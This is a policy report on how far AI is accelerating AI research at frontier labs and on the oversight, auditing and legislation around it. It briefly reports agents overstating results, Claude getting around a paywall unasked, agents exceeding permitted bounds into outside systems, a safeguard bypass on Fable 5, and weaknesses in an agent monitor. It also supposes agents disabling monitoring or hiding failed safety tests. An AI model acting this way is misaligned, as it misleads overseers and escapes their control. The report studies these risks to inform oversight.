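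*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts instead from the doubled rate of progress in METR's assessment and works back to how much the staff's work has sped up. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If the growth in computing power has not sped up, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before for overall progress to double. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, assumed two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms, the work must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, she thought the figure might by now be about 10.

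This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, which Cotra found surprising. But her result depends heavily on the starting figure. Her calculation implies that better algorithms normally account for half to two-thirds of progress. If she had started with Ord's 1.4 instead of 2, algorithms would be improving about 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and researchers would have to be working about three times as fast, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. That is near Kwa's estimate for the spring. The public evidence is not enough to determine whether AI has made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast or ten times.

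### Google DeepMind's figures

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment.

AI was writing most of Google's production code by then, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. Google is therefore an example of how far the share of AI-written code can rise without any measurable effect on the pace of research.

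The two companies' results may differ for several reasons. Anthropic may use agents more in research and less in routine software. Google DeepMind may have more work that AI cannot speed up, or its index may be too coarse to detect a small change. Each company also built its own index, and no outside team has published a study of Google DeepMind like METR's study of Anthropic. Google DeepMind's account has also changed. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. He may have had newer information, but an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

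### Tests of open-ended research

Researchers can also give an agent a whole research problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and that the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had prior knowledge of the method and still did not fully solve the problem.

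Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers human researchers had worked out but not yet published (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the judges had already answered these questions themselves, and the agents could not have found the answers online.

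These tests have their own weaknesses. A problem that people have already solved may be an unusually good one, and the comparison leaves out the ideas those people tried and abandoned. Both tests also used weaker models than Anthropic's unreleased ones. Still, both groups found that agents that could write and run the experiments did not come up with good enough research.

OpenAI's November 2026 report breaks down agents' success on research tasks by task length and type. A single average can hide large differences. In the British and American tests of 2024, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better on short tasks than on long ones. But success rates don't measure speed, because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents and can discard bad results. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has said it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can do an AI researcher's job by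 March 2028.

### Can all these findings be right?

An agent that is useless on its own can still be very useful to an expert. Suppose an agent has ten ideas for a training method and nine are bad. Working alone, it may spend its whole budget on a bad one and write a confident report about it. But a researcher who can recognise the good idea in an hour may save a month. An outside tester running the agent alone would record a failure, while a company whose researchers use it would record faster progress. METR's doubling at Anthropic is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's results, since Anthropic's staff said that AI was mostly assisting them.

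The doubling also fits Ramez Naam's view that the feedback from AI to AI research is far too weak to sustain itself. Better tools could double the pace for a year or two, after which it would fall back as good ideas became harder to find. To prove Naam wrong, METR would need to show that each new model speeds up research enough to make the next improvement arrive sooner. METR saw hints that some growth rates had recently risen further, but one year of redacted data is too little to establish this. Naam's critique is a strong argument against treating the doubling as proof of runaway growth, but a weaker one against the doubling itself.

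Many forecasters had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Even Ord's figure of 1.4 is above that range.

### The companies' thresholds

The largest AI companies have committed to stronger safeguards once AI speeds up or automates their research beyond a certain point. Anthropic sets out its threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, last revised in July 2026, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. The table paraphrases OpenAI's threshold as of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's as of September 2025.

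| Company | Threshold | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is going, or the company expects it to go, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause | Protect its models against the best-resourced hackers, including governments, and monitor activity throughout its own AI development |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meet a high standard of security |
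| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated: either an agent surpasses human research scientists, or a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Stop further development until it has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Strengthen security and review the safety of large-scale internal use |
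| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Apply still stricter security, with the same review |

All three companies address internal use, which the voluntary tests under NSM-25 did not. But each company measures its own progress and decides whether it has reached a threshold. The speed thresholds also tend to warn late, because nobody can measure a sustained doubling until it has gone on for some time. Anthropic partly avoids this by counting what it expects as well as what it has observed.

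Kwa pointed out another weakness in the doubling test. The number of processors also grows quickly, and Anthropic does not count that growth as AI's contribution. By his calculation, if a laboratory had eight times as many processors in two years and its researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would be about five times as fast when the company reached its threshold.

### Anthropic's risk reports

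In a report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of later evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

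Another difficulty, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains, was that Anthropic based much of its case on internal tests, monitoring and survey answers that it did not publish. In April, the company wrote in the technical document for Mythos Preview that the speed-up was "well short" of a sustained doubling and was more in engineering than in research judgement.

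By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low in its second report, but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best tests for research tasks. Those tests can no longer show that a new model is below the threshold.

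In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

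METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", and that METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

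The public sentence was accurate about Anthropic's central estimate. But a reader would have concluded that the company was safely below its threshold, when it privately thought it might be above. The public learned of the difference only because Anthropic gave METR the private version and let METR describe it.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give the company time to strengthen its safeguards before the danger becomes serious. If Anthropic recognised months late that its models had crossed the threshold, it lost some of that time.

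In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in the filing that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had met the threshold, judging both by the current pace and by what it expected from its next models. It did not announce what it would do, only that it was evaluating the implications.

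Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to keep automating AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan in the October version of the filing. In that version, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not close the loop.

### What the figures reveal about oversight

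Most of the measurements from 2026 concern speed or ability, so they are only indirect evidence about oversight. A laboratory could double its speed and still check its work well, or stop checking without getting any faster.

Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight it gets. For example, if agents make 100 changes to a laboratory's code each day, 30 of which are important enough for a person to read, and staff read 20, the gap is 10. If the agents then make eight times as many changes and staff read twice as many, 240 need reading and staff read 40, so the gap grows to 200. It would grow less if agents made fewer mistakes than people do, or if reliable AI reviewers read most of the changes.

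Chan and colleagues see some advantages in automation. Agents leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with employees. Staff who no longer write routine code could also spend that time on checking. Whether they do depends on the company, and a general measure of speed would not show it.

The researchers therefore proposed 14 measures for tracking automation and its effects. Several of them concern oversight directly.

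| Measure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the choices that matter most |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether time saved on coding goes into checking |
| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | How much damage an agent could do before anyone stepped in |
| Incidents in which AI subverts its instructions or controls | How often agents work against the people supervising them |
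| Reviews of past oversight | How many errors people caught, and how many they missed |
| Division of computing power | Whether safety research is growing along with other research |

The easiest measures to start with would be permission lists, records of high-stakes decisions and data on researchers' time. Reviews of past oversight would take the most effort, because someone has to recheck finished work for errors that the first reviewer missed. The measures are more informative together. If AI was making more of the important decisions while staff were finding more faults in its work, the company would have good reason to worry, even if neither trend was alarming alone.

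Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report it to governments confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. OpenAI has called for compulsory reporting. Outsiders can estimate a few measures, such as staff numbers, but companies would have to supply most of the data on oversight.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities, which would have helped show whether safety research was keeping pace. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check halfway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

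The tests of open-ended research also produced evidence about oversight. Epoch AI found that the agents' reports overstated their results, so a manager who read only the reports would have been misled. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the specialists who rejected the agents' work had studied the same question themselves. A laboratory running hundreds of projects at once would struggle to find such a specialist for each one, especially in new areas where nobody has yet done the work by hand.

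The evidence on monitoring is mixed. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found weaknesses in it as of July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this. Anthropic disclosed that Claude, while working on an internal statistics project, got around a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia without anyone asking it to. Anthropic found out about this incident, but known incidents don't show how many others its staff missed.

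## Voluntary testing, outside audits and the Super Intelligence Force

Since June 2026 President Trump has mostly asked frontier laboratories to let officials test their models, and has left the companies to arrange their own audits. His administration compelled a company once, when it made Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. These measures do not give officials a regular view of the AI that companies use in their own research. Outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let in have had the closest look so far.

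### From 90 days to 30

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the news alarmed officials in an administration that had resisted regulating AI. By May, White House staff had drafted an order under which laboratories would voluntarily share such models at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026).

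Trump planned to sign the draft on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony a few hours before. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), drawing on reporting by Semafor, reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, had each phoned him. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies in their race with China. Security officials in the administration had wanted 90 days, while industry lobbyists preferred about two weeks. OpenAI had broadly supported the original plan.

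Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, provides for up to 30 days. Its section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the White House's text. That clause covers developing models as well as releasing them, so officials cannot use the order to make a laboratory seek approval for its research.

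### What officials test

A developer that wants a review first asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials and using a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities". If the model qualifies, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. This early release is meant to let organisations such as power companies repair their systems before attackers have similar tools.

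The order's threshold depends on hacking ability, and the order includes no equivalent of Biden's 2024 test for models that can build dangerous models. A model that was excellent at planning AI experiments but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Most strong research agents probably would, since good programmers tend to be good hackers, but officials would learn how well these agents attack computers without learning how much of the laboratory's research they do.

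CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has no direct role under the order, although officials must consult its parent agency. Separately, Google, xAI and Microsoft signed testing agreements with CAISI in May, and Anthropic and OpenAI continued theirs, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major models before and after release, but did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

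Officials explained the details of the new review to a handful of companies on 4 August but decided not to publish them. They showed the companies the document but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the people who are supposed to follow it have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

Some of the contents leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks, but officials did not clearly define the last two conditions. Models that anyone can download are exempt. Officials from several offices carry out the review and encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to launch as possible.

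Favoring launch-ready models greatly limits what officials can learn about automated research. Laboratories often run their research agents on model versions that are months from launch. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public, and a review in the last 30 days of such a period would start after five months of internal use.

One leaked provision could directly affect internal use. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, understood these employees to be the company's own staff. If so, a laboratory might have to stop using its best research agent for up to a month, which would give it a strong reason to keep the review short or avoid it. But the restriction may apply only to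 the copy that officials are testing, in which case the laboratory's research could continue as before.

Trump did not specify what should happen if the reviewers find something alarming. They can tell the developer and help trusted partners prepare, but the order gives them no power to delay a release. The Congressional Research Service also warned that major developers might decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

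### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government stopped access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

On 12 June the government directed Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

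The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It called the reported behaviour routine defensive work.

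The government did not publish its directive or name the law behind it. That law was most likely the 2018 law on export controls, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such notices about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's staff.

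Trump's promise not to require licences limited only what officials could do under one section of his order, so it did not protect Anthropic from export controls, a power Congress had granted separately. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) said the controls effectively created a licensing regime that could spread to other laboratories.

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. It did so in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

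Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. He added that the department could bring the restrictions back. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, with its own engineers available to help test them.

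The suspension restricted internal use only by the user's nationality. As Anthropic described the directive, an American engineer could have kept using Mythos 5 to build its successor, but a British colleague could not. The government examined how well the safeguards stopped outsiders from misusing the model, which has little to do with whether Anthropic's staff could check the model's research.

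### The September accord

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their agents had exceeded their permitted bounds during tests and reached other organisations' systems. Until then, most of the pressure on the White House had concerned criminals and foreign states misusing AI. Now people also wanted to know what laboratories would do about their own agents, and Axios reported growing calls for companies to disclose such incidents publicly. The August framework contained no process for these disclosures.

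Trump dismissed talk of losing control of AI and blamed such talk on "negative forces", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He nonetheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (part of SpaceX). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the accord's wording on hacking to the incidents three signatories had disclosed. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI tests in May, did not sign.

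The companies committed themselves to four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
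- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and ensure that the company deals with the problems.

A laboratory therefore gives its evidence to an auditor it chooses, and a bad finding goes to the laboratory's own board. The signatories did not promise to tell the government or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that they also did not agree on a common way of testing. They did promise to meet regularly and develop standards.

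An auditor who checks only whether controls work "as intended" could miss the most important weakness. Suppose a company has a program that reads 1% of its research agents' logs and alerts staff to anything suspicious. If the auditor confirms that the program reads that 1% and the alerts arrive, the control works as intended, even if 1% is far too little to catch a rare but serious fault. A good auditor would probably point this out, but the accord does not require anyone to judge whether the controls are sufficient.

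The accord is still broader than the June order in one important respect. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its wording, under which companies are supposed to monitor models "during training and deployment". The duty therefore begins long before release, and it also covers alignment, which the cyber test leaves out. A research agent that tampered with its own laboratory's monitoring software would be accessing a system in an unintended way. But the companies made no promise about how much research they would delegate to AI, or how well their staff would have to understand it.

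### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

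The Force had adopted its charter by 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the count began with the charter, the report is due in mid-February 2027. Press accounts of the charter mention dangers to banks, farms, transport, energy and the water supply, but not automated AI research. The Force could still take up that subject under standards for advanced models.

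The charter also raises the question of whether laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. If the duty covered attempts by a laboratory's own agents, officials would hear when a research agent tried to switch off its monitoring. If it covered only outside attackers, they would learn about theft and misuse but little about whether laboratories can control their agents.

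For now the Force relies on warnings. It told laboratories to report incidents and said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Because Congress did not create the Force, it cannot fine companies itself, although some of its members run agencies that can.

Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has said he expects rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how financial regulators manage risk. He may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

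Such an AI body would need legal backing like that of FINRA, an industry organisation for American stockbrokers. Stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. These powers rest on laws passed by Congress. Without similar laws, an AI body could write standards and criticise members that ignored them, but a laboratory could leave when the criticism became inconvenient.

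### Auditors by 31 December

Force officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the first dates for carrying out the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates from a White House statement.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check on the safety of its models |
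| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to review compliance |

The auditors arrive a month before the companies have to settle their minimum standards, which an auditor would normally check them against. The board committees may meet on the day those standards are due. By then, an auditor hired at the end of December would have had little time to examine anything. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, and the commitments remain voluntary.

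But early hiring could be useful if the auditors help to improve the standards. The White House statement also describes their job more broadly than the accord does. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor who took that literally would test the models as well as check the paperwork, and would test new versions as they appeared.

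### Evaluators inside the laboratories

METR, an outside organization, had already been able to question Anthropic employees and see internal data, including data on unreleased models, for its autumn study of the company's research. METR took no payment, whereas an auditor under the accord will work for the company it examines.

Because METR wrote its own report, a bad finding could become public this way. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, so readers could not check much of the reasoning.

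METR's access to Anthropic's private risk report shows how much a single outside reader can add to what the public knows. Redactions limited what METR could prove, but it still reported publicly that the published version understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

METR and Redwood Research studied the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. Their study came closer to testing human oversight than anything in the government's review, because staff cannot correct misconduct that the monitor misses. An evaluator can publish criticism, but only the company can decide whether to change the system or stop using the agents in the meantime.

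A company should be able to withhold some details, because a full description of a monitoring system's blind spots could help an attacker and training methods are valuable to rivals. But the company decides what counts as confidential, and it also has an interest in the report's conclusion. A second outside group could read the unredacted report and state publicly whether the redactions change its meaning. Officials with security clearances could do the same, though companies might then worry about leaks or government interference.

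### Models that a company keeps for its own research

Suppose a company trains a model and decides never to sell it, but staff use it to run experiments, write training code and test the next model. The oversight arrangement determines whether anyone outside the company would examine it.

| Arrangement | Would an outsider examine the model? |
|---|---|
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Probably not, because the 30 days lead up to a release and officials prefer launch-ready models |
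| Export controls | Possibly, if officials learned that the model existed and had a security concern |
| September accord | Probably, but only the company's own auditor |
| Access like METR's | Yes, if the company agreed |

The order lets a developer ask whether a model "under development" meets the threshold, so a company could tell the government about its March model. But the company would have little reason to do so, because the process exists to prepare for a launch and the company will not launch that model.

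Whether the accord covers a model used only inside the company depends on what "deployment" means. Researchers often call a company's own use of an unreleased model internal deployment, and under that definition the controls and the audit would cover the March model all year. A company could also argue that deployment means giving a model to customers. Monitoring would then stop when training ended, just as the model started work on its successor. The companies could settle the question by stating in the minimum standards due on 31 January that internal use counts as deployment.

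### Self-policing and its critics

The administration argues that private companies lead the world in AI and that the government should be their partner. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasts this with Biden's "top-down" approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance also praised working with companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

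The voluntary approach has some advantages. A laboratory's engineers know far more about its research agents than officials do, and they can change a control in days. The best public evidence on automated research came from access that Anthropic granted voluntarily, while the government's own review covered hacking. Six competitors also made the same promises at once, so each has less reason to fear losing business by being cautious.

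Critics reply that companies are not required to keep their commitments. Responding to the June order, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said voluntary frameworks were "not enough" and the government needed the power to block dangerous releases, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected that a rulebook cannot work if only the companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wants oversight handled by a civilian agency that the public can question.

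Others fear that the government has too much power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the unpublished review a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* that an opaque process would let an administration use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons.

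Both complaints can be right. No rule in the accord stops a company from ignoring its auditor. A company that followed every recommendation could still be barred overnight from serving its customers, as Anthropic was in June. Officials have strong powers over a model on sale if they are willing to stretch export law, but much less influence over a laboratory's everyday research, which they rarely see.

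Some legal enforcement is possible. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over misleading statements, so a laboratory that falsely claimed to have been audited would risk legal action. Agencies can also require testing in their contracts, as NSPM-11 encourages. But these remedies mostly punish false claims or protect buyers, so a laboratory that honestly admitted its staff could no longer follow its AI agents' work would not have broken either kind of rule.

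The accord will be hardest to keep if an auditor reaches that conclusion, because the board committee would then have to slow the company's research, possibly for months, while five competitors carried on. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn their commitments into law. Anthropic has gone further and asked for a statutory process, with clear and public rules, that would let the government block unsafe deployments by any frontier developer.

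## Disclosure laws and bills in Congress

The largest AI companies must by law report to California some of the risks from models they keep for their own use. But no American law clearly requires them to report how much of their research is done by AI, or clearly allows an official to halt that research because people can no longer supervise it. Members of Congress have proposed both kinds of law. Their bills differ mainly in whether they cover a model before its release and in how much danger an official would have to show to stop one.

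A hypothetical example helps to compare the laws and bills. A laboratory with revenue of $20 billion a year finishes training a model in January and never releases it. By June the model does most of the laboratory's research, under human supervision, and the laboratory's models are improving twice as fast as a year earlier. Nobody has been hurt, nobody has stolen the model, and its agents have not evaded the staff who monitor them.

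### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

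SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The law lists a model evading its developer's control as one way this could happen, but does not list faster research. The laboratory in the example would have to send its summaries, but could leave out the doubling if it judged that the doubling did not create such a risk. It also would not have to file an incident report, because loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone.

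A company's own promises fill part of this gap. If the laboratory's framework commits it to stronger security once its pace of progress doubles, as Anthropic's policy does, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a breach. The attorney general can't bring such a claim against a laboratory that made no promise about the speed of research. SB 53 therefore gives voluntary thresholds some legal force, but also gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

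New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules, Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reports and whistleblowers.

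The European Union's rules mention automated research more directly. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show they comply. The code lists self-improvement and models that autonomously create or improve other AI systems among the sources of loss of control. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also report serious security breaches within five days, including any in which a model copies its own weights out of the company.

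European officials could still have trouble applying these duties to the January model, because the duties depend on a developer placing a model on the EU market. The preamble to the AI Act also excludes some purely internal uses, unless they are essential to providing a product to others. A regulator could argue that research on the next product is essential to providing it. But the European Commission's strongest power is to order a model off the EU market, which gives it little leverage over a developer that never placed the model there.

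Congress has also legislated on future AI, but only for the military. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, it told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee has to forecast how AI could approach or reach human-level general ability, compare American progress with that of adversaries, and develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such systems. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The forecast could include research agents, but the act does not require laboratories to give the committee any data about these agents.

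### The FRONTIER Act

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act*, in July 2026. The bill borrows much of its language from California's law but goes further, especially for the biggest companies.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report with each release; report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
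| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; send Commerce a summary of risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety continuously and report at least every six months |

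The auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework. The licensed organisation would judge whether the framework was good enough, which the White House accord of September does not require anyone to do. The organisation could examine unredacted records, question staff and look at internal use. It would send its report to Commerce and the company at the same time, so the company could not get it weakened before Commerce saw it.

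The assessors would have to weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, so a very useful research agent could pass with more risk than a less useful one.

Loss of control would count as a serious incident even if nobody was hurt, so the laboratory would have to report any agent that escaped its supervisors. But Obernolte and Trahan did not mention automated AI R&D by name, and the doubling alone would not count as an incident. The outside assessment would probably cover it, since a good assessor would ask whether staff could still check the agents' work.

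Trahan has since reworked the bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that her version adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement (RSI). The roundup describes RSI as AI systems helping to build new models "with little human involvement". If the final text used that definition, the laboratory could argue that its research did not qualify as RSI because people still supervised it.

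### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. The company could then ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days and be renewable. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison.

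The Secretary would struggle to justify an order based on the doubling alone, because the Secretary would have to connect faster research to a possible incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. However, the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk, so the disaster itself may not have to be imminent. If the laboratory's agents had started hiding failed safety tests, the Secretary could argue that a serious risk already existed, even if any harm was a year away.

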